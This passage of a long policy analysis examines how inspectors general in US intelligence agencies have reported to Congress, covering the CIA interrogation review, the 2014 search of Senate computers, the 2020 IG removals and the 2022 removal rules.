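Some of these outcomes look right. A discrimination complaint belongs elsewhere, and the office referred the allegation about foreign sales to the Defense Department's IG and two law enforcement agencies. The refusal over the review panel is harder to judge, because the complainant was a former intelligence employee and the law now covers former employees if the complaint concerns their time as employees.

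The first two rows of the table are more troubling. The office rejected both complaints as not urgent, but its reasons mostly concern the evidence, which belongs under the credibility test. Johnson kept the two tests apart in 2025 by asking whether the allegations would be an urgent concern if true. Under that approach, an order to spy illegally on Americans would surely qualify, and the employee could have asked for guidance and gone to the committees even if the IG disbelieved the story. In the second case, the office received more evidence after its 14-day deadline and may look further, but that gives the employee no route to Congress. A drafter should require the IG to assume the allegations are true when applying the definition of urgent concern, and to judge the evidence only afterwards.

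Seven complaints are too few to show whether the IC IG sets the bar too high. The office would have reported the same zeros if the complaints were weak, if it was too strict, or if employees with strong complaints had stayed away after seeing what happened to the one about Gabbard. The count also leaves out complaints that employees took to other IGs, such as the CIA's. Because it covers only complaints received in those six months, it shows none reaching the committees' members, although Fox delivered the Gabbard complaint to the Gang of Eight in February. To judge whether the procedure works, a committee would need the full text of the rejected complaints, with names removed, and the dates on which each employee asked for and received guidance.

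## Checking what inspectors general in secret agencies have told Congress

The complaint about DNI Gabbard is recent, and much of it is still secret. Older cases, which officials have since largely declassified, let a reader follow an IG's findings from discovery to result. Most come from the CIA. Three measures make them comparable:

- Speed is the time between the IG's office learning of a problem and Congress hearing of it.
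- Reach is the number of members who received the information. A committee chair can ask hard questions, but it takes a majority to cut a program's money.
- Change is what the agency, Congress or the President then did differently, and for how long.

Speed can flatter an office that learned of the problem late, so each case should also record when the IG first heard.

### The 2004 review of CIA interrogations

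In 2002 the CIA began holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons. It used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of the 119 known detainees. These included slamming people against a wall, keeping them awake for up to 180 hours, and waterboarding, which brings a person close to drowning.

The CIA's IG, John Helgerson, learned of the agency's detention and interrogation program in November 2002, after a detainee named Gul Rahman died. By then the CIA had held at least 22 people at two sites, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The CIA's head of operations, James Pavitt, told the IG's office of the death, and in January 2003 he asked it to investigate the treatment of another detainee. The committee also heard of Rahman's death in November 2002, but the CIA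 described the site where he died as a foreign government's prison that the agency only funded.

Helgerson's staff interviewed the people who ran the program. A senior interrogator told them that officers argued about the methods only by phone, while the cables made everything look "all rosy." An IG who had read only the files would have missed the disagreement.

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) described mock executions, threats with a handgun and a power drill, and excessive waterboarding. The office also doubted that anyone could easily measure whether particular techniques had produced intelligence. The CIA's general counsel had called the draft "imbalanced and inaccurate," and James Pavitt, the deputy director for operations, had wanted it to conclude that the program saved lives. Senate staff later checked the examples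 Pavitt supplied and found them almost entirely inaccurate.

The review then reached its readers in stages:

- **May 7, 2004.** Helgerson finished the review.
- **May 17.** His office sent it to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House advisory panel, as the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Letter re Final Report of Special Review* (2004) records.
- **June 22.** George Tenet, the CIA's director, sent it to the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, with a request to limit access to them and committee staff.
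- **July 13.** Helgerson briefed the House committee's two leaders in person.
- **January 5, 2006.** The DNI's office refused to give the full Senate committee more than 100 documents related to the review.
- **September 6, 2006.** The CIA briefed the full Senate committee on the interrogation program for the first time, on the day President Bush acknowledged it in public. By then 117 of the 119 detainees had already entered CIA custody.

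Four members therefore had the review 46 days after Helgerson finished it, but about 19 months after his office first heard of the program. The rest of the Senate committee got its first briefing on the interrogations 852 days after he finished the review. The CIA said it also briefed the full House committee that fall.

The CIA had already briefed committee leaders on the techniques in the fall of 2002 and again in early 2003, according to passages of the review quoted in Point of Order's *The CIA OIG Report on Enhanced Interrogations and Congressional Briefings* (2009). Helgerson's review added an account that the program's managers had not written.

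### What the review changed

On June 4, 2004, Tenet suspended the techniques. In his cover letter (CIA, 2004), he told the committee leaders that interrogators would only ask questions until a legal and policy review was complete. It is hard to say how much Helgerson influenced this decision, because the photographs of abuse by US soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had appeared that spring and the Justice Department had just backed away from part of its earlier legal analysis.

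The pause lasted about two months. In July, senior national security officials approved the techniques for Janat Gul, a detainee whom a CIA source had linked to a plot against the United States before the November election. Interrogators began using them on him on August 3. The source later admitted to fabricating a meeting that Gul had supposedly arranged.

The CIA also responded poorly to Helgerson's recommendations. He had recommended a study of the techniques' effectiveness within 90 days. The agency had two of its senior officers write an informal assessment based on briefings from the program's managers and nine documents. In January 2005 Porter Goss, the new director, asked whether this was enough, and Helgerson said no. Helgerson had also recommended that the CIA brief the President, but no record shows that anyone did so until 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Graphic report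 on CIA interrogations, torture released by Senate panel* (2014).

The review may have delayed a congressional investigation. In early 2005 the senior Democrats on the two committees, Senator John Rockefeller and Representative Jane Harman, pressed for a full inquiry. Vice President Cheney responded by briefing the committees' leaders himself, the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney held briefings on interrogation* reported. In April, just before the Senate committee voted on Rockefeller's proposal, its Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, had Helgerson brief several members. By Helgerson's account, Roberts wanted the minority to leave "knowing this is in good hands." The proposal failed. That July Goss asked Helgerson to finish his existing reviews before opening new ones and told him that, as far as he knew, Congress was satisfied. Yet Rockefeller was still seeking an inquiry, partly because Helgerson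 was not examining all of the program.

An IG's inquiry is a reason for a committee to wait for particular facts, but the committee can easily make the mistake of no longer asking about matters outside the inquiry's scope.

The review had its largest effect years later, when the Senate committee began its own study in 2009. A criminal investigation kept committee staff from interviewing CIA officers, so they relied on interviews that Helgerson's office had conducted soon after the events. The committee published its summary and conclusions in December 2014, almost six years after President Obama had ended the program. Helgerson's office had also corrected the CIA's account of Khalid al-Masri. CIA officers told committee staff in March 2006 that he had ties to al-Qaeda, but the IG later determined that officers who questioned him had quickly concluded he was not a terrorist.

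### A softer version for two members

Helgerson's briefing of July 13, 2004, is the closest thing in this record to an IG playing down an abuse. According to the CIA's *Memorandum for the Record* (2004), he told Harman and Goss, then chair of the House committee, that much had gone right, that the interrogations were legal, and that no detainee who died had undergone the enhanced techniques.

Helgerson's statement about deaths was true only under a narrow definition. Rahman died, probably of hypothermia, after CIA officers left him partly naked and chained to a concrete floor. Untrained officers at that site often used harsh methods that were never added to the official list. A member who heard only Helgerson's statement could have concluded that the deaths were unrelated to how the CIA treated its prisoners.

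In fairness to Helgerson, he also told them that interrogators had waterboarded one man 183 times, beyond what he thought the Justice Department had agreed to. He said the department's legal opinion did not address the interrogations as the CIA actually carried them out. The memorandum is also weak evidence, since the CIA's own congressional affairs chief wrote it. *Goss and Harman's July 13, 2004 Briefing on the IG Report*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, treats Helgerson's line on the deaths as word play and the memorandum's author as unreliable. To avoid this problem, a committee should hear the IG without agency officials in the room. Pavitt and the general counsel both attended this briefing.

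Senate staff found that the written review also repeated inaccurate claims from CIA officers about the program's effectiveness, and that nobody had corrected them. The CIA's IG did worse in the Iran-Contra affair, when he missed key facts, but the post was not yet independent.

### The director investigates the investigator

In April 2007 Michael Hayden, Goss's successor, told his aide Robert Deitz to examine how Helgerson's office conducted its work. Deitz, who had been Hayden's general counsel at NSA, answered only to him. Senior operations officers had complained that Helgerson criticized them unfairly, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The ABA Journal's *CIA Investigator Investigated* reported that critics also said his long inquiries second-guessed old decisions and forced officers to hire lawyers.

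An agency head has a legitimate interest in whether an IG's investigators are fair and competent. But Hayden's aide was reviewing the office that was investigating Hayden's officers, and its staff would have known who was reading their files. Frederick Hitz, a former CIA IG, called the inquiry "a terrible idea" because an agency that reviews its own IG has a conflict of interest.

The inquiry became public in October, six months after it began. The House committee's chairman, Silvestre Reyes, called it "troubling" in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers criticize CIA inquiry*. On October 17 Senator Ron Wyden (2007), in *Wyden Speaks on Senate Floor About CIA Inspector General Investigation*, described the concern as bipartisan, praised the Republican vice chairman's statement, and said it was up to the DNI to act next. Deitz met Senate committee staff the same day. CIA officials told the committee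 that the director had to attend to morale and that the inquiry had found instances of "bias" against the interrogation program among the IG's staff.

In January 2008 Hayden reported that Helgerson had "chosen to take a number of steps" to make his investigations more efficient and transparent. Helgerson kept his job. It is unknown whether the episode made his staff more cautious. It is also unclear whether an agency head's review of the IG's office counts as an unresolved dispute that the IG must report to the committees. A drafter could remove the doubt by requiring the agency head to notify the committees before starting such a review.

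### The search of the Senate's computers

The Senate staff who studied the interrogation program worked at a CIA facility, on a network called RDINet that the CIA had built for them. The committee and the CIA had agreed that the Senate's part of the network would be closed to CIA staff except for technical maintenance. Early in January 2014, CIA officers suspected that the Senate staff had obtained internal CIA summaries of the interrogation files. Between January 9 and 12, technicians searched the Senate's drive at the direction of CIA lawyers.

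On January 15 John Brennan, then the CIA director, told the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, that her staff had improperly accessed CIA documents. Feinstein accused the CIA of searching her staff's files. The IG, David Buckley, opened an investigation on January 30, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014). Eight days later the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible computer crimes.

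Buckley finished his investigation on July 18. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) found that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly entered the Senate's drive, and that the technicians had not been candid in their first interviews. The CIA's security office had also reviewed some of the Senate staff's e-mails after Brennan had ordered his staff to stop. The report found no factual basis for the accusation against the Senate staff.

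Brennan informed Feinstein and the senior Republican, Saxby Chambliss, and apologized. The IG's office issued an unclassified summary. The Justice Department brought no charges. A Senate aide told PBS this was partly because the computers were on a CIA network and subject to monitoring. Brennan then convened an accountability board. The Verge reported in January 2015 that the board had decided the five "acted reasonably" because the rules for the network were unclear.

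Buckley's work protected the Senate staff from a false accusation, and Congress learned his conclusions within weeks. It did not lead to discipline, because the director chose who would judge the findings. The case is a poor test of how well an IG informs Congress, since Feinstein already knew of the search and had raised it with the CIA.

### When an inspector general clears the agency

Buckley's report also favored the CIA on one point, finding no evidence that Brennan had ordered the monitoring of the Senate staff or known of it at the time. The two lawyers had told colleagues that he ordered it.

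In 1996, the *San Jose Mercury News* linked the Nicaraguan contras, rebels whom the CIA supported, to the crack cocaine trade in Los Angeles. Many readers concluded that the CIA had helped bring the drug into American cities. Hitz, then the CIA's IG, reported in January 1998 that he had found no evidence that the agency or its employees had conspired with the dealers in the story. The second volume of his report, later that year, showed that the agency had kept working with some people it had reason to suspect of trafficking.

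The second volume makes the first more believable, because an IG who wanted only to protect the CIA would hardly have published the second. Members of Congress should expect a credible exoneration to include something the agency would have preferred to omit. They should also check which question the IG set out to answer, because "Did the CIA conspire with these dealers?" is much narrower than "Did the CIA tolerate drug trafficking by its allies?"

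### The cases side by side

The table also includes a case that began in 2002, when a congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks asked the CIA's IG to examine whether individual officials should be held accountable for the agency's failures. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Faults Officials for 9/11 Failings* noted in 2005 that Goss was among the members who requested this and that, by the time the IG finished, he was the director who had to decide on discipline. He declined to start proceedings.

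| Case | Speed | Reach | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA interrogations, 2004 review | 19 months after the IG's first notice, 46 days after the review was finished | Four members in 2004, the full Senate committee only in 2006 | Two-month suspension, then renewed use |
| September 11 accountability review, 2005 | More than two years after Congress asked | Classified, with a public summary in 2007 | No disciplinary proceedings |
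| Contras and cocaine, 1998 | About 17 months after the newspaper's charge | Everyone, through a public version | Cleared the CIA of conspiracy, but not of working with suspects |
| Inquiry into the IG's office, 2007 | Six months, through the press | Everyone | Some new procedures in the IG's office |
| Search of Senate computers, 2014 | Findings within weeks of the IG finishing | Two committee leaders, then everyone through a summary | An apology, but no charges, and a board excused the five employees |

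The 2014 findings spread fastest and widest but led to no discipline, so speed and reach did not guarantee change. The narrow circulation of the 2004 review probably mattered, though, because the members who heard of the program in 2006 had more power over it together than four leaders had alone. Within about 18 months of that first full briefing, both chambers had voted to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed the bill. The Ukraine complaint moved faster and had a larger effect, but a whistleblower, the press and a House majority hostile to the President all added pressure.

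The table includes only cases that became public. If an IG's warning led a director to end an abuse quietly, the episode would probably still be secret, so the table may understate how often IGs succeed. It may also omit abuses that no IG found.

### What scholars and GAO say

GAO reported in 2011 that IGs had identified about $43 billion in potential savings in fiscal year 2009, roughly $18 for every dollar in their budgets. These figures support the case for IGs in ordinary agencies, but they are of little use in judging IGs in secret agencies, because a wrongful detention can't be measured in dollars saved.

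Light argued in his 1993 book *Monitoring Government* that IGs concentrated on catching people who broke rules and paid too little attention to whether programs were well designed. The interrogation review only partly fits this criticism. Helgerson questioned the program's legal basis and its results, but his most vivid findings concerned officers who had exceeded their instructions, and the officials who approved those instructions faced no consequences.

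The closest study of secret agencies is Shirin Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), which compares five IG reviews of national security programs. Sinnar, a law professor at Stanford, credited the best of them with exposing violations that no court had examined, but found that they seldom brought remedies for victims or consequences for senior officials. Five reviews are too few to estimate how often IGs succeed, but her finding matches the CIA cases.

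None of this measures what IGs prevent, because officers who drop a plan for fear that an IG might ask about it rarely write that down. Occasionally some evidence survives. In the late summer of 2004, interrogators asked to extend the use of the techniques on Gul. A CIA lawyer objected that the agency risked criminal liability and wanted the record to show that it was not acting hastily. Headquarters approved only more sleep deprivation, and the interrogators never used it. The lawyer may have been thinking of Helgerson's review, or only of Abu Ghraib and the Justice Department's nervousness. A committee could collect better evidence by asking the agency's lawyers each year, in closed session, which proposals they had rejected or changed and why.

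### Too close, or too eager

Critics have accused IGs in secret agencies both of trusting their colleagues too much and of treating them too harshly. Helgerson, who had spent most of his career at the CIA, faced both accusations over the same program. The Senate study's findings suggest that his office relied too much on what colleagues told it about the program's results. Operations officers complained that the office treated them as suspects and punished them for following orders in a frightening time.

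Both sides had a motive for their criticism. Senate Democrats wanted to show that the CIA had misled its overseers, including its IG, and the IG had investigated the officers who complained. The evidence that the review was too trusting is stronger than the evidence that the IG's office was biased, because Senate staff compared the review's claims with the CIA's own cables. The CIA never published the instances of bias it said it had found, and its spokesman said in 2007 that Hayden had accepted the vast majority of the office's findings.

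The charge of overeagerness still matters because an investigation can damage a career even when it finds nothing. CIA officers complained fairly about inquiries that lasted for years. A statute can set target dates for finishing investigations, require the IG to tell people promptly when they are cleared, and direct complaints about the IG's fairness to someone outside the agency. To guard against excessive trust, a committee can ask the IG which of the agency's factual claims the staff checked against original records and which they accepted on an official's word.

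## How inspectors general were removed in 2020

Helgerson kept his job when the CIA's director investigated his office, but President Bush could have dismissed him. A President could remove any Senate-confirmed IG at will, provided he told Congress why. Over six weeks in the spring of 2020, President Trump removed two such IGs, including the IC IG, and replaced two acting IGs.

### The 30-day rule

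Under the 1978 Act, a President had to give Congress his reasons for removing an IG, but he could do so afterwards. The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 required him to send the reasons in writing at least 30 days ahead. Section 3033 has a similar rule for the IC IG, with notice going to the intelligence committees.

Neither rule limited what the reasons could be. In 1978 a Senate committee wrote that it expected a better justification for removal than that the IG's work had embarrassed the executive, but Congress put no such test in the law (Garvey, 2021, *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*). In 2008 the House approved a clause that would have allowed removal only for cause, but the final act left it out. IGs disagreed about for-cause protection, and some people feared it would isolate IGs from agency heads.

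Congress meant the 30-day notice period to give members time to argue against a removal and use their power over laws, money and nominations to change the President's mind. For this to work, Congress had to learn the real reason for the removal, and the IG had to keep working while members objected, but neither happened in 2020.

### Reagan in 1981 and Obama in 2009

On January 20, 1981, his first day in office, President Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting IGs. Representatives Fountain and Frank Horton, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House committee responsible for the Act, warned that this could politicize the office. The dispute faded after Reagan renominated five of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025), Fountain said at a hearing that April that the worst damage was that people now saw IGs as "political appointees,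 who expect to be removed with each change in administrations." After Reagan, incoming presidents left IGs in place until 2025, but this was only a custom, and it did not protect an IG who angered a president mid-term.

The 2008 rule had its first test within a year, when President Obama removed Gerald Walpin, who had objected to the settlement with the Sacramento charity. On June 10, 2009, a White House lawyer, Norman Eisen, phoned Walpin and gave him an hour to resign or be removed. Walpin would not decide, and the White House cut off his access to his office, staff and e-mail that day. Obama wrote to Congress on June 11 that he would remove Walpin in 30 days because he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him. After senators of both parties asked for more explanation, Eisen wrote that the agency's bipartisan board had requested the review that led to the removal, and that Walpin had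 seemed confused and disoriented at a board meeting in May.

Walpin sued, arguing that the White House had removed him before the notice and had given no real reason. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in January 2011. The opinion by Henderson (2011), in *Gerald Walpin v. Corporation for National and Community Services*, turned on two readings of the law:

- Paid leave is not removal. Walpin stayed on the payroll until July 18, more than 30 days after the notice, and the law gave him no right to go on working in the meantime.
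- A President who writes that he has lost confidence in an IG has given a reason. This meets the "minimal statutory mandate," and the law imposes no clear duty to say more.

The ruling is narrow because Walpin had asked for mandamus, an order that compels an official to perform a duty, and courts grant it only when the duty is clear and indisputable. He had not properly asked the court to declare what the law meant. Henderson also stressed that the notice was meant to start a fuller discussion with Congress, and that in Walpin's case it had.

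Senator Joseph Lieberman, whose Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee received the letters and oral briefings, agreed. In the committee's *Lieberman Comments on Walpin Firing*, he said the White House had followed the letter and the spirit of the law. Grassley, the Senate's most persistent defender of IGs then and later, disagreed and held up a nominee to get information. The watchdog group POGO's *Lessons Learned from Obama's Removal of CNCS Inspector General* put much of the blame on Congress, which had dropped the for-cause clause and so permitted a minimal explanation.

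### Five offices in the spring of 2020

Trump's notices of 2020 closely followed Obama's wording. These are the five cases:

| Date | Official | Who took over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3 | Michael Atkinson, IC IG | Thomas Monheim, general counsel of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Dismissed |
| April 6 | Glenn Fine, acting IG, Defense | Sean O'Donnell, who remained the EPA's IG | Displaced, then resigned |
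| May 1 | Christi Grimm, acting head of the IG's office, Health and Human Services | Nobody, though Trump nominated Jason Weida as IG | Stayed |
| May 15 | Steve Linick, IG, State | Stephen Akard, director of the department's Office of Foreign Missions | Dismissed |
| May 15 | Mitch Behm, acting IG, Transportation | Howard Elliott, who still ran the department's pipeline safety agency | Displaced |

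#### Michael Atkinson

Atkinson had sent the Ukraine complaint toward Congress in the summer of 2019. When Senator Chuck Schumer asked IGs to investigate any retaliation against whistleblowers, Atkinson replied in March 2020 that the past six months had been "a searing time" for whistleblowers. Late on Friday, April 3, Trump told the intelligence committees that he would remove Atkinson in 30 days, saying he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him (UPI, 2020).

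The next day, Trump was more specific, telling reporters that Atkinson had done a terrible job, had taken "a fake report" to Congress and had never come to see him about it (Jalonick, Freking and Riechmann 2020, *Trump suggests firing watchdog was payback for impeachment*). Atkinson said in a statement that it was hard not to think he had lost the President's confidence by doing his legal duty (Good Morning America, *Inspector general fired by Trump urges whistleblowers to keep speaking out*). He added that he understood a President could remove IGs "for cause," which overstated his protection, since the law required no cause.

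#### Glenn Fine

Fine had been the Defense Department's acting IG since 2016. On March 30, 2020, the council of IGs chose him to chair a new committee overseeing the $2 trillion coronavirus relief law (Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, 2020). A week later, Trump replaced him as acting IG with O'Donnell. Fine also lost the chair, because the law reserved it for a serving IG.

Fine returned to being the office's principal deputy, The Washington Times (2020) reported, and Trump nominated Jason Abend, an adviser at the border agency, as the permanent IG. Inside Defense said Fine's move was "not technically a demotion" but sidelined him. Fine resigned on May 26. Trump had not dismissed him from any office, so the 30-day rule did not apply.

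#### Christi Grimm

Grimm, the principal deputy at Health and Human Services, ran the IG's office while the top post was vacant. In early April her office reported that hospitals were short of tests and protective equipment. Trump publicly disputed the report, which House members cited in a letter that House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats published. On April 25 the New York City Bar Association's *Protecting the Independence of the Federal Inspector General Offices* (2020) warned that Trump might remove a third IG after Atkinson and Fine.

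On May 1, weeks after Grimm's unwelcome report, Trump nominated Weida, a federal prosecutor, to replace her. A President may fill a vacant post, and Grimm went on running the office because the Senate never confirmed Weida. But an acting official has reason to take a nomination with that timing as a warning.

#### Steve Linick

Linick, the State Department's inspector general, was examining whether Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had used department staff for personal errands. His office was also reviewing Pompeo's 2019 emergency declaration, which allowed arms sales to Saudi Arabia and other countries without the usual review by Congress. On May 15 Trump notified Congress that he was removing Linick because he had lost confidence in him. Pompeo said publicly that he had recommended the removal.

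#### Mitch Behm

The Transportation Department's confirmed IG, Calvin Scovel, had retired, and his deputy, Behm, had taken over. On May 15 Trump announced a nominee, Eric Soskin, and made Elliott the acting IG in the meantime. House Democrats objected that the office had been looking into whether Secretary Elaine Chao had favored Kentucky, the state of her husband, Senate majority leader Mitch McConnell. Elliott also held another job in the department, where he worked under Chao.

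### Leave, and an acting replacement from outside

The White House used two methods that gave the 30-day rule little effect. In the first, the President sent Congress the notice and put the IG on paid leave the same day. The IG formally held office for another month but could not enter the building, read files or direct staff. Atkinson learned of his removal on the evening of the notice and did not work in the post again. If Congress had persuaded Trump to reverse the removal in the fourth week, someone else would already have run the office for most of a month.

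A sentence in the law preserved personnel actions other than transfer or removal, and Obama's lawyers had relied on it to justify suspending Walpin. The appeals court accepted this reading, so the White House had good legal grounds for the leave in 2020.

The second method is to choose an acting IG from outside the office, passing over the deputy. The notice rule covered the removal of IGs but did not mention acting IGs. The Vacancies Act, which lets a President temporarily fill Senate-confirmed posts, does not appear to expressly restrict him from replacing one acting official with another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* (2020). Trump could therefore replace Fine and Behm without waiting 30 days or giving a reason.

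An acting IG controls the office from the first day and can read the open files, learn who complained, and decide which inquiry gets more staff. This is most dangerous when the acting IG still works for the agency's head. Elliott could, in principle, have read complaints about the pipeline agency he ran. On May 26, the White House still described Akard as director of an office in the department he was now supposed to investigate. O'Donnell was in a better position because he was a confirmed IG with no other job at the Defense Department, although he had to run two offices at once.

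Talking Points Memo's *Grassley Says White House 'Failed' To Give Good Reason For IG Firings* reported that Grassley, a Republican, called the acting IGs' double roles a "glaring conflict of interest." The White House said the acting IGs would consult ethics officials. That would help when an IG can step aside from a single case, but not when the office's whole job is to oversee the IG's own department.

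Choosing an outsider does not by itself prove a plan to make the office less independent. Monheim came from an agency that the IC IG oversees, but he was a career intelligence lawyer and was the IC IG in 2023 under President Biden.

### The argument over confidence

Eight senators led by Grassley wrote to Trump on April 8 that citing lost confidence, without further explanation, did not meet the law's requirement. The White House (2020) replied on May 26 in a letter from Pat Cipollone, the President's counsel. He argued that IGs are executive officers, that the Constitution puts the President in charge of all such officers, and that a President who has lost confidence in one has a right and a duty to remove that person. The Act allows the President to remove an IG. Cipollone also relied on the Walpin ruling and pointed out that Trump had used language similar to Obama's.

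He also questioned the notice rule itself. He cited Harmon's 1977 opinion and the first President Bush, who in 1989 signed the law creating the CIA's IG but said he would explain any removal as a courtesy rather than a legal obligation.

A President may have a good reason for removing an IG that would humiliate the IG if it became public, as Eisen's description of Walpin probably did. That supports keeping the explanation confidential, but not omitting it. "I have lost confidence" only restates the decision to remove someone. Confidence is also an odd test for an IG, who is supposed to tell Congress things the President would prefer it not to hear.

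Grassley said that he had never disputed the President's power to remove IGs and only wanted the reasons. Cipollone's letter contained none, so on June 4 Grassley blocked two nominees, including Christopher Miller, Trump's choice to direct the National Counterterrorism Center. Eight days later he had an explanation for each removal, which he shared with the Senate in *Statement of Senator Charles E. Grassley* (Grassley, 2020).

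In Linick's case, the State Department sent four complaints about how he had handled the leak of one of his reports to a journalist. It alleged that he failed to refer the leak formally to the IGs' council, picked the Defense Department's IG to investigate it, broke e-mail rules, and refused to give State's leaders the resulting report. Grassley noted that nobody had verified these claims and that the council did not usually investigate leaks. An IG might also properly refuse to give internal papers to the agency he oversees.

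To explain Atkinson's removal, the White House sent Congress a transcript of Trump's remarks to the press and said they were the President's official reasons. The transcript arrived 70 days after the notice and about 40 days after the removal took effect. Grassley inferred that Trump had objected to how quickly Atkinson moved the complaint, or to his part in the impeachment. Grassley disagreed with the removal because Atkinson had only kept to the legal deadline, but he concluded that the White House had now complied, and he let the nominee go forward.

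So the White House could satisfy the rule by telling Congress that the President had dismissed an IG over a complaint that the law required the IG to handle. The critics' larger objection was that such a reason almost never becomes known. A President can simply write "lost confidence," which gives no specific claim to check, and anyone who suspects reprisal has to prove it from documents that the White House controls. In the Walpin case, congressional staff interviewed witnesses and reviewed more than 4,300 pages, but the White House withheld key records and no committee with the power to demand them did so.

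### What later inquiries found about motive

The evidence is strongest for Atkinson, because Trump gave the reason himself and his counsel adopted it. In 2026, ODNI, again under Trump, released Atkinson's files as a case against how he handled the complaint. The release does not show that Trump removed him for any other reason.

The evidence that Linick was removed in retaliation is circumstantial. Pompeo denied retaliating and said he had not known about the inquiry into errands, though he had answered written questions about the arms sales. Linick testified that he had told senior aides to Pompeo about the errands inquiry. In August 2020, after Linick's removal, his office found that Pompeo had declared the emergency lawfully but that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians. In April 2021 it found that Pompeo and his wife had broken ethics rules by asking staff for personal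 favors. Pompeo therefore had a reason to fear the errands inquiry, but this does not prove that he acted for that reason.

The Transportation Department's inspector general's office reported in March 2021 that Chao had used staff for personal and family tasks. Prosecutors had declined to bring charges. Nobody has shown that Trump replaced Behm to stop this inquiry, and Presidents ordinarily fill vacancies. Suspicion about Fine's removal rests mainly on timing, since he lost his post a week after other IGs chose him to oversee the relief money.

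In both departments, career staff finished the inquiries after the IG left, so replacing an IG does not necessarily suppress a case. Suppressing one may be easier in a classified agency, where few people have read the file and the public does not know it exists.

Atkinson apparently foresaw that he might be stopped. According to ODNI, which presents it as misconduct, he contacted the IGs of the State, Justice and Defense Departments during the Ukraine inquiry to see whether they could continue if he was. By May 15, 2020, Trump had removed or replaced the heads of two of those three offices. The release does not link those decisions to the Ukraine complaint, but other IGs are a poor backup when the same President can remove them. GAO, which works for Congress, would be a safer backup if it had the clearances.

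## The 2022 removal rules and the dismissals of January 2025

Congress responded to the removals of 2020 with the Securing Inspector General Independence Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. The President could still remove an IG for any reason, but the Act tightened the procedure. Each of its four main rules corresponds to something that happened in 2020.

| What happened in 2020 | What the 2022 Act requires | What a President can still do |
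|---|---|---|
| Trump told Congress only that he had lost confidence in Atkinson and Linick | Written notice at least 30 days ahead, with "detailed and case-specific reasons" | Remove an IG for a detailed but bad reason |
| The White House put IGs on paid leave on the day of the notice | The IG keeps working for the 30 days unless the President finds a threat and reports it to Congress | Find a threat to "legitimate Government interests" |
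| The acting IGs at State and Transportation came from the management of those departments | The IG's deputy takes over, or a senior employee of some IG's office | Choose a compliant employee from another IG's office |
| Offices went for years without a permanent IG, as at the Defense Department | After 210 days without a nominee, the President must give Congress his reasons and a target date | Explain the delay again every year |

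The 2022 Act's rule on reasons would have helped Grassley in Linick's case. He got the State Department's four complaints about Linick 28 days after the notice, when the removal was about to take effect. The Act would have required them in the notice itself, and Grassley could have checked them while Linick still had access to his files. But the Act sets no standard for a good reason. A President would comply if he wrote that he was removing an IG for sending a whistleblower's complaint to Congress and identified the complaint.

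The limits on leave use a list of threats from another federal law, quoted in Soskin (2025), *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, a court filing by a former Transportation Department IG. A President may put an IG on leave during the 30 days only if the IG's presence would endanger people, lead to the destruction of evidence, cause loss of or damage to government property, or "otherwise jeopardize legitimate Government interests." He must then tell both houses of Congress in writing which threat he found and why, who investigated the IG, and what any completed investigation found. The ground of "legitimate Government interests" could cover almost any IG whom a President distrusts. In a secret agency, it would be especially easy to argue that an angry official with access to many compartments is a danger.

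When a post falls vacant, the IG's first assistant, normally the deputy, runs the office. Only the President may choose someone else, who must already be a senior employee of an IG's office. The President must explain the choice to Congress 30 days ahead. These limits would have kept out Akard and Elliott, but not O'Donnell, who was a confirmed IG elsewhere. The rule applies when an IG "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job. It does not mention dismissal, and lawyers have long argued over whether the same words in the Vacancies Act cover officials the President has fired. A new statute should add the word "removed."

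Finding these rules in the U.S. Code requires reading the notes as well as the main text. Congress moved the 1978 Act into title 5 in the same month that it passed the 2022 Act, and the Code's main text did not immediately include the 2022 changes. In February 2025 Soskin still quoted the old wording, "the reasons," from section 403, and cited a note headed "Amendments Not Shown in Text" for the limits on leave.

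### What Congress left out

In June 2021 the House passed a stronger bill, the IG Independence and Empowerment Act, mainly with Democratic votes. It would have allowed a President to remove an IG only for listed causes such as neglect of duty, malfeasance or abuse of authority. The 2022 Act left out this restriction, as the 2008 Act had left out a similar clause.

Congress probably left out a for-cause clause mainly because it lacked the votes. The Senate was evenly split, so the clause needed Republican support, and even Grassley accepted the President's power to remove IGs. The clause's legality was also in doubt, because in June 2020 the Supreme Court had struck down for-cause protection for the single head of a consumer protection agency. Members who feared the same result for IGs could see a notice requirement as safer, since it doesn't restrict the President's decision.

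The 2022 Act amended the general law on IGs, which covers the Defense Department, NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office. The CIA's IG and the IC IG hold office under their own statutes in title 50, and the older removal terms in those statutes still apply unless Congress has amended them too. When Trump removed Atkinson, the IC IG's removal clause set no standard for how detailed the reasons had to be and did not bar paid leave. Committee staff should therefore check each IG's clause separately for the standard of explanation, the right to keep working, and the choice of an acting IG. A statute for a new secret agency should spell out all three and not rely on the general law.

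### The e-mails of January 24, 2025

The 2022 rules had their first serious test on a Friday night, on the fifth day of Trump's second term. About 17 IGs received identical e-mails from the White House personnel office. According to CBS News, the two-sentence e-mails said that "due to changing priorities" the recipients' posts were terminated "effective immediately." The dismissals covered all but two cabinet agencies, according to the Associated Press's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* (2025). The agencies then cut off the IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings.

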